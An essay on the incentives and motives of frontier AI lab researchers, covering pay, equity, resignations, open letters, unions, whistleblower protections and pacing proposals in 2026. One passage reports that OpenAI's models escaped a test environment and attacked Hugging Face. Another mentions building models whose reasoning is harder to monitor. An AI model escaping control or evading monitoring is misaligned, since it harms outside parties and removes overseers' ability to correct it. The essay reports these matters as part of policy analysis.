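In the summer of 2026, a source told Axios that Dario Amodei was concerned that new recruits were coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. People online mocked this concern, with replies collected by The Next Web including "Breaking: people work for money" and "Local man discovers economy". The engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly paid more than any other AI lab, so it was odd for its chief executive to complain that people came for the pay.

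The point of the jokes is that anyone would take such a well-paid job and that only a naive employer would expect otherwise. This is the ordinary incentives explanation in brief. But the worry about employees who came for the money is more reasonable than it sounds, because they would have more reason to resist a costly pause.

The story is weak evidence of what recruits want. It rests on one unnamed source, and Amodei can only infer his employees' motives. Recruits may also have both motives. An executive recruiter told Axios that the moves were partly about money and partly about "some ego about changing the world".

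Even people who are already rich may stay in their jobs for the money. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to many newly wealthy technology workers, said clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended. People who have become rich very quickly may not trust the money to last, so they may put off leaving for a long time even if they aren't greedy.

### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit terms

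A few people have given up money, or expected to, when they left a lab. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 and resigned in 2024. Under OpenAI's exit terms, he could keep his vested equity only if he signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to say anything that would harm the company's reputation.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms on the news site Vox in May 2024. The promise lasted for life, and people who signed could not mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

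After Piper's article, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the threat to do so and was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that company documents containing such terms had his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, according to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article about people who have left the labs.

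He did not know this when he refused, so his choice is still good evidence that he was willing to give up 85% of his wealth, a sacrifice far outside the range of the Swedish and Swiss studies. But he was making that sacrifice for the right to speak. If he had signed, he could have left OpenAI and kept the money.

The exit terms also make it harder to know why other people left. Someone who signed them could not criticise the company in public, so outsiders could not tell whether that person had resigned because they thought the work was dangerous or had left for a better job. Before May 2024, therefore, probably fewer people objected publicly than left because they objected.

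### What Coxon gave up

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Coxon has not said how much equity he lost. Suppose Anthropic granted him $4 million of stock, vesting evenly over four years, at the April 2026 price of $25.91 a share. The first six months' stock would have been worth $500,000 at that price and $1.6 million at the IPO. By leaving early, he would have given up $1.6 million that two more months of work would have earned him.

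Most people would find that hard to do. It was easier for Coxon, who still had equity in OpenAI and may already have been rich enough not to need the money. A new graduate with debts would have made a much greater sacrifice by giving up the same sum. Coxon also gained public attention from his post about resigning, which had more than 115 million views, though he could hardly have expected so many.

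Coxon's account of why he left is more informative than the money. He worked on capabilities, and at first the job felt much like any other mathematical research. He assumed others would deal with the philosophical and strategic questions. Later he became frightened of the models he was about to help train. According to Huxiu, he decided to leave after discussing the next year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. Some people in those talks no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time, or countries to reach an agreement.

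In the comparison between *b* and *p* × (*s* + *o*), Coxon seems to have changed his mind about what the company's work would lead to. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that it would have to cut corners under pressure to race. Nothing suggests that he had started to care more about other people. This fits someone with ordinary or better values who had not thought hard enough about the job when he took it.

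### The people New York Magazine interviewed

In October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including Coxon and Kokotajlo. According to Huxiu's summary, they left in different years and for different reasons. Some feared losing control of AI, while others objected to military work or thought they could study AI's effects on jobs better from outside the companies. Many had known about the risks before they joined, and some had joined because of them. They left after losing trust in the companies and their leaders.

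Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on the superalignment team, and moved to Anthropic in 2024. He later left Anthropic too. In his view, OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the dangers and described its competitors as irresponsible. Both then concluded that they should build more powerful models. Moving to Anthropic did not settle his doubts, although an observer might have counted him as a success for the company's mission.

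Kokotajlo described the labs' reasoning as a kind of moral debt, in which they gather power and money now by advancing a technology they admit is dangerous, and promise to use that power for good later. He had tried to change OpenAI from within, and found that its leaders listened carefully, agreed with him and then did nothing.

Others who left did not turn against AI work itself. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, an organisation that aims to audit AI companies' safety practices independently. Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's research on the economic effects of AI, was more concerned about a painful transition for workers than about extinction, so it would be a mistake to count her departure as a protest against capabilities work.

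The interviews also suggest why leaving is hard even for people who could afford it. After Kokotajlo left, a researcher told him that he was now nobody and asked who would protect him. Coxon said staying at a lab could be a way to cope with feeling powerless, because people there could at least watch the next model being trained. These motives are part of *b*, but salary figures don't measure them.

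Safety staff also leave well-paid jobs at AI labs, so a departure from a lab isn't necessarily a rejection of capabilities work. David Robinson, who had led work on OpenAI's safety framework and been responsible for the safety reports on 12 model releases, explained his resignation in The Atlantic that same month. He thought that companies like OpenAI should run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where an ordinary human error can't cause a disaster, but he and his colleagues had been too busy rushing from one release to the next to consider such a fundamental change.

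### The people who never joined

Some researchers also choose not to join the labs in the first place. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), the economist Bharat Chandar of Stanford University and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas explain why they stayed in academia while friends and colleagues left for the labs. They accept that the labs offer a great deal, including access to models months ahead of anything the public can use. But they worry that if all the experts work for AI companies, nobody outside will know enough to govern what the companies build.

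Their choice shows that some people with attractive alternatives value independence and public service over a lab career. It is weaker evidence about capabilities engineers, because an economist and a lawyer would probably not have trained models at a lab. Professors at good universities also have secure and interesting jobs, so they may be giving up mostly money.

Cases like these disprove the claim that everyone would take the money, but they can't show how common refusal is. SignalFire's figures imply that about a third of OpenAI's recruits left within two years. Some presumably left because of moral objections, and others to found a start-up, shorten their commute or take a better offer. The few who gave interviews were unusual in being willing to talk, and journalists had good reason to choose those with dramatic stories.

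People who never apply are even harder to count. Suppose 10,000 engineers are good enough for a frontier lab, and 4,000 of them refuse to apply because they think the work is wrong. Someone who studied only lab employees would miss these refusals, which leave no record, and might conclude that engineers always follow the money. The lab's staff could look exactly the same if only 40 engineers had refused.

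To include people who stayed away from frontier labs, researchers could survey everyone who has recently finished a doctorate in machine learning at a leading university, whatever job they took. They could ask respondents whether they had considered a frontier lab, what offers they had received and how much more pay would have changed their minds. The answers would still be partly hypothetical, and people turn down hypothetical money more readily than real money.

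## What would change the choices?

Every proposal for changing these choices assumes something about why people make them. Better pay for safety work won't attract an engineer who thinks the danger is imaginary, and more evidence of danger won't sway one who already believes in it but doesn't want to give up the money.

### Paying more for safety work outside the labs

If ordinary incentives explain why people do capabilities work, safety organisations could try making better offers. Suppose a donor wants to move 100 researchers who earn $2 million a year in salary and stock to an institute that pays $180,000, about the top of the range at the UK AI Security Institute. Making up the difference would cost the donor $182 million a year.

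| What the donor aims for | Extra pay per researcher | Yearly cost for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Match Anthropic's pretraining salaries, without equity | $170,000 to $670,000 | $17 million to $67 million |
| Pay 15% less than the lab | $1.52 million | $152 million |
| Match the lab in full | $1.82 million | $182 million |

The middle row assumes researchers would accept a pay cut at the upper end of the ordinary range suggested by the Swedish and Swiss wage studies. Even the full $182 million is small by the industry's standards, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Assuming GiveWell's charities save a life for $5,000, matching the lab's pay would be a better use of the money than donating to them if each year of a recruit's work lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in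 22 million.

The real cost would probably be higher. An institute could hardly pay new recruits $2 million and their colleagues $180,000. If it gave 200 existing staff the same raise, the total extra cost would be $546 million a year, or nearly $5.5 million per recruit. The labs could also respond by paying more, as OpenAI did when Meta was recruiting its staff.

The donor could instead spend the $182 million on about 1,000 more researchers at $180,000 each, not counting the cost of computing power and offices. Hiring people away from the labs is the better plan only if each of them is worth ten of these recruits, or if their capabilities work does so much harm that it is worth paying them to stop.

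A common objection to raising safety salaries is that high pay attracts people who don't care about safety. Suppose 100 qualified people apply at $180,000, 80 of them committed to preventing a catastrophe, and 500 apply at $1 million, 200 of them committed. The committed share falls from 80% to 40%, although the number of committed applicants more than doubles. The higher salary therefore helps employers who can recognise commitment, but may leave others with less committed staff.

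The reply is that willingness to accept low pay is a poor measure of commitment. Some committed people need higher pay because they have children or debts, and some people who would take a modest salary have little interest in AI risk. Motives also matter more in some jobs than in others. If a researcher finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, it hardly matters whether they did it for the money. Someone who decides which risks to study, or whether to publish a result that will annoy a powerful company, needs to care about more than money. People who came only for the pay would also be the first to leave when a lab offered more.

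### Changing what evaluators own

Some lab employees judge whether a model is safe to train or release. Suppose one of them holds $4 million of the company's shares and reports a fault that delays a product and lowers the share price by 5%. The report would cost that person $200,000. If the company had paid them the $4 million in cash instead, the report would have cost them nothing directly.

Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares is meant to remove a selfish reason to approve a dangerous model and a source of motivated reasoning. The investment-advice experiments suggest that a lab should do this from the start, since selling their shares later might not undo a bias the evaluators had already acquired.

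Paying evaluators in cash rather than equity wouldn't make them independent. A company can also take away a salary, as Carlsmith pointed out when discussing his own equity. Evaluators would still have friends at the company, and the managers who receive their reports would still own shares. Outside evaluators avoid some of these problems, especially if somebody other than the lab pays them.

*Windfall equity* here means company shares that pay out only under stated conditions. For example, an evaluator might receive $1 million of stock only if outside auditors found no serious safety incident for five years. If releasing a doubtful model raised the chance of an incident from 2% to 10%, approving it would cost the evaluator an expected $80,000 (8% of $1 million). Holding the model back would cost about $50,000 if it lowered the share price by 5%, so the evaluator would have a financial reason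 to be cautious.

Once an incident had happened, though, an evaluator who reported it would lose the whole $1 million, so the scheme could encourage people to hide what the company most needs to know. It also can't add a penalty for causing human extinction, because ordinary shares would already be worthless if everyone died. The conditions would have to concern smaller accidents or broken promises, and an evaluator could meet all of them while missing a danger that could cause extinction.

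### Asking recruits about the share price

A lab can try to screen out selfish recruits. Anthropic gives all candidates a culture interview, conducted by an employee nominated for the task. One applicant told Axios they remembered being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. A former employee said the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them, which may explain why other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Candidates also describe a moral dilemma they have faced.

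The stock question seems to be fairly new. Two former employees said it wasn't part of the process in their time, and posts on Blind, an anonymous site where people discuss their employers, suggest that interviewers were using it in 2025.

Candidates can easily lie when interviewers ask whether they would accept the company's stock becoming worthless. Those who care only about money have every reason to say yes. One person on Blind told their interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. If interviewers reject people who admit this and accept those who hide it, the question favors dishonest candidates.

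Some candidates also pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. Aline Lerner, who founded an interview-preparation company, said the expense makes sense if it raises a person's salary by $200,000.

An employer could learn more about candidates' commitment by asking for a real sacrifice, such as lower pay, but a frontier lab would learn little from a modest cut. Someone whose best alternative pays $500,000 would accept $1.9 million instead of $2 million even if they cared only about money. The lab would learn something if the candidate had a $2 million offer from a rival, but the cut would also put off committed people who needed the money. Anthropic doesn't negotiate over pay, so its candidates can't prove their commitment by asking for less.

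A graduate with no shares can sincerely tell an interviewer that they would accept a collapse in the share price, then feel differently with $10 million at stake. Someone committed to Anthropic's mission may also be willing to do capabilities work, because many people believe the mission requires the company to build the best models. The interview may help find people who would support a costly pause, but it won't reduce the number of people training models.

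### Making capabilities work disreputable

Some critics hope that stigma would keep people away from the labs. Whether it would work is a separate question from whether lab employees deserve it. Stigma lowers the status of a capabilities job, so it could influence people with ordinary values, and even selfish people who enjoy admiration. It will have little effect on someone whose friends all think the work is heroic.

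Studies of pay in disreputable industries suggest that labs would have to pay researchers more if capabilities work became disreputable. The largest premium in a Swiss study that covered weapons and tobacco was about 15%. For a lab with 1,000 researchers earning $2 million each, a premium that size would cost about $300 million a year, which is very little compared with what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing.

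These pay gaps reflect not only stigma but also people's private dislike of the work and other differences between industries. They also don't measure how many people stayed away.

More worryingly, stigma might drive conscientious people away from capabilities work. *Devil's Advocate*, a post about what happens when such people avoid a dangerous field, argues that their refusal slows or even stops the field if it has too few able people. If the field already has enough, the work continues and the people doing it become less thoughtful on average. The post argues that AI already has enough able people, and that careful people should join the strongest teams.

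The experiment with harmful jobs offers some evidence for this, since moral scruples changed the workforce noticeably, though without making it wholly unscrupulous.

Stigma against capabilities work could leave a lab with a much smaller share of scrupulous researchers without slowing it much. Suppose a lab has 1,000 capabilities researchers, 600 of them scrupulous, and stigma drives out 300 of the scrupulous ones. The lab fills 240 of the vacancies with people who don't care about the risk. It now has 940 researchers, so its work slows by about 6%, but the share who are scrupulous falls from 60% to 32%.

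Whether that is a good result depends on what scrupulous people do inside a lab. A reply to *Devil's Advocate* says that they don't make much difference, because the companies exist to produce AI and nobody can refuse to produce it and keep the job. If so, the 6% slowdown is pure gain. But if 600 worried researchers could together force a lab to delay a dangerous model, half of them would be a lot to give up for such a small slowdown.

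Stigma can also silence people. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, said people long avoided speaking publicly about the danger for fear of seeming alarmist or extreme. Calling lab employees evil might have a similar effect. An engineer who admits to a 20% P(doom) invites more blame than one who says the technology is safe, which gives others a reason to deny the danger.

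### Telling people more about the danger

If researchers underrate the risk, better evidence should change their minds and perhaps lead them to change jobs. July 2026 provided a rough test of this, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident was vivid evidence that developers could lose control of their AI systems.

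Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too fast, according to The Irish Times. Paul Christiano said in September that he now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). Several safety staff had resigned from the big labs in the preceding months.

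Nobody knows how many capabilities researchers changed jobs because of the attack. Among people who were already worried, it seems to have changed what they demanded more than where they worked. These people didn't need more information about the risk. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a colleague wrote in a group chat that his warning was what they had all been saying.

Coxon's account suggests that information would help more at some companies than at others. In his resignation thread, which Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces, he described Anthropic's staff as locked in a race because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Changing their minds would require showing that a rival could be trusted or that an agreement was possible. More proof that AI is dangerous might even strengthen their belief that they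 must win the race.

Coxon's decision to leave didn't follow directly from a new fact. He called it mostly a gradual emotional process, after which something "snapped". This fits the idea that people can accept a danger without feeling it. He urged other researchers to imagine what the next few years would be like, which may affect such people more than another forecast would.

Accurate information could also lead some safety researchers to take better-paid capabilities jobs. They may overestimate how much one career can achieve, as most people in the mouse experiment overestimated their own influence.

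Teaching people to think differently may do more to counter motivated reasoning than giving them different things to read. A lab could borrow the method that worked in the lawsuit experiments and ask new recruits to write down the best argument against their work and the events that would make them resign, then return the list to them each year. This would be cheap, but people can reinterpret an old promise, and a lab has little reason to encourage staff to plan their resignations.

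### The letter of July 2026

Many people who wouldn't quit alone will support a limit that applies to everyone. By late July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

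The appeal's supporters included leaders of AI companies as well as safety researchers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and Meta's chief AI scientist. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the appeal.

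The letter won wide support partly because its demands were modest. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that it called for preparations that would make a slowdown possible, rather than for an immediate slowdown, and avoided spelling out the worst dangers. People could therefore sign without agreeing about how bad the risk was. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

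A researcher might support a limit but refuse to quit because the two options differ in what they cost and achieve. Suppose one researcher quitting lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, while a limit on every lab lowers it by one percentage point but reduces the value of the researcher's shares by $500,000. The table uses the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million for a statistical life. The last row also includes the lives of 150 acquaintances, each valued at a tenth of the researcher's own.

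| | Quitting alone | A limit on every lab |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the researcher | $1.82 million a year | $500,000 |
| Value of the added safety to someone who cares only about themselves | $14.20 | $142,000 |
| Value to someone who also cares about 150 acquaintances | about $227 | about $2.27 million |

The person in the last row should keep the job and support the limit. This is not hypocritical, because the two choices have very different results. The completely selfish person would oppose the limit unless it cut the risk by more than 3.5 percentage points.

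One signature is less futile than one resignation. Someone who quits alone loses the $500,000 whatever everyone else does, while a signatory loses it only if the limit comes into force, in which case they also get the extra safety. If signing raises the chance of a limit by one in 100,000, the person in the last row gains about $23 of expected safety for $5 of expected loss.

A public letter also helps people coordinate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI start-up Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need to act together. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose 1,000 researchers would each refuse to build a dangerous model if at least 600 others did too. If each expects only 300 others to refuse, none of them will. Seeing hundreds of colleagues' names on a letter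 could change that, but only if the signatories would act.

Signing the letter is weak evidence that they would, because nobody who signed promised to stop work. Most signatories also ran little risk of angering their employers, since both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea in statements to CNN. The letter shows that support for coordination is common among lab staff, but not how much they would sacrifice for it.

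### Organising inside the labs

Researchers can bargain with their employer together instead of quitting one by one. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced in September 2026, aims to help workers hold companies to their safety promises. Mishkin suggested that people wondering whether to leave should also ask how to use their leverage if they stay.

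That leverage is considerable because good researchers are scarce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers criticised it. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including a California bill on independent audits. But an OpenAI spokesperson said the company bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology. Executives also had other reasons to adapt, since the public was turning against AI and some regulation looked inevitable.

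*AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that researchers don't need an official union. Under US labour law, as few as two employees acting together can gain some protection from dismissal, at least when they strike over working conditions. Many safety demands concern working conditions, such as the size of safety teams or the danger that AI systems will replace the researchers. On other issues the law protects them less, but a lab would still find it hard to replace dozens of its best people.

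The essay suggests that employees at different labs could make agreements that their companies can't. Companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, and The Irish Times reports that the labs feared this. Suppose OpenAI told its staff to build a model whose reasoning would be harder for people to monitor, because Anthropic would otherwise do it first. OpenAI's researchers could ask Anthropic's whether they would also refuse to build one. If both groups refused, neither company would need to fear that the other was getting ahead. The essay acknowledges that such a deal might be borderline legal, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model.

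Google DeepMind staff in the UK voted in May 2026 to form a union, which Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* describes as a first for a frontier AI company. Their main concern was military use of AI, so the vote shows that well-paid researchers will organise over a moral issue, but not that they will do so to slow capabilities work.

Companies can also resist. In early October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes them as safety researchers accused of leaking details of experiments, and says the accusations now appear to be false. Either way, the firings may have made other employees more cautious.

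Many of the people with the most bargaining power also own the most equity, so a strike that hurt the company would cost them the most. Their power may not last, since the labs are trying to automate AI research. A lab that no longer needed most of its researchers would have little reason to fear a strike.

### Protecting people who speak out

A worried employee can stay in a lab and warn the public or the government, but may lose a lot of money by doing so. If someone has $2 million of unvested shares and sees a 20% chance that speaking out will get them fired, the expected loss is $400,000. OpenAI's old exit terms similarly used the threat of losing vested equity to keep former employees quiet. Legal protection for whistleblowers would reduce the expected loss for people who care about the danger but not enough to risk that much money.

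Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that these laws don't help an employee who fears something that isn't yet illegal. Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in a 2024 open letter. California passed an AI law with some whistleblower protection, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

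A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting employees, former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

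The main weakness of whistleblower protection laws is that retaliation is hard to prove. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the two events were unconnected and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and colleagues considering a complaint may assume she was fired for objecting. Companies are also good at finding anonymous sources, for instance by checking who opened a leaked document unusually often.

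Whistleblower protection wouldn't by itself move anyone from capabilities to safety work. Worried engineers could even become more likely to stay in capabilities work, because they would feel able to speak up if things went wrong. Whether that is good depends on whether anyone with power listens.

### Rules that bind every lab

A lab that slows down alone may fall behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing on 30 November 2026 that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that waited 90 days before using each new model to build the next could therefore lose its whole lead. If every lab had to wait 90 days, their order would stay the same, and each would have more time to check its models.

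In September, Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI said that month that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks.

In November, Anthropic went further and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve its security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also testing a 14-day wait between training a leading model and using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days after a large advance, and to let the authorities stop the training or release of models that don't meet safety standards.

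Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from capabilities teams, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. This may be the clearest case so far of capabilities researchers switching to safety work in large numbers. They didn't have to resign or take a government salary, and presumably they kept their shares. Hiring 100 such people away at full pay would cost a donor $182 million a year, but a company can reassign them, and later move them back, by changing its priorities.

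Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's training delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its listing documents in October, before presenting it as a safety measure. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. So the delay hasn't yet tested whether Anthropic's employees would accept a pause that made them poorer.

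As of early December, the United States still had no law of the kind Amodei wants. Senate negotiators had discussed requiring AI companies to take reasonable precautions, but Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) said this was unlikely to become law because President Trump considered existing powers adequate. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have released a draft bill that would require independent safety audits and protect whistleblowers. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the bill would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, so it could replace stronger rules with weaker ones.

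Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials and the companies set on 3 December. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These steps may make the companies' promises easier to check, but a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty.

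Even a strict American law might not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate that agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

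Binding rules don't depend on researchers becoming kinder or better informed. If a lab can't train its next model until it meets a safety standard, it will pay for more people to help it meet the standard. An engineer who wants only money and interesting work may then choose safety. But somebody has to write and enforce a standard that measures real safety, or the labs will hire people who are good at passing the test.

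The table matches each measure to the explanation under which it is most likely to work.

| Measure | Works if the main cause is | Does little if |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay outside the labs | Ordinary incentives, or selfishness if the new pay matches the lab's | People think the work is safe, or the labs raise their offers |
| Cash instead of equity for evaluators | Short-sightedness due to motivated reasoning, or selfishness | Evaluators fear for their jobs or their friendships |
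| Windfall equity | Selfishness or ordinary incentives | Evaluators can hide the incidents that would cost them their shares |
| Hiring for commitment | Selfishness, if employers can detect it | Candidates can fake the answers |
| Stigma | Ordinary incentives, especially the wish for status | Researchers' own friends admire the work |
| Better information about the risk | Short-sightedness | People already accept the danger, or don't want to believe in it |
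| Joint letters and organising | Ordinary incentives | Too few people will act when it costs them something |
| Whistleblower protection | Ordinary incentives | Retaliation is hard to prove, or nobody acts on the warnings |
| Rules that bind every lab | Any of the three | Governments don't enforce them, or labs elsewhere ignore them |
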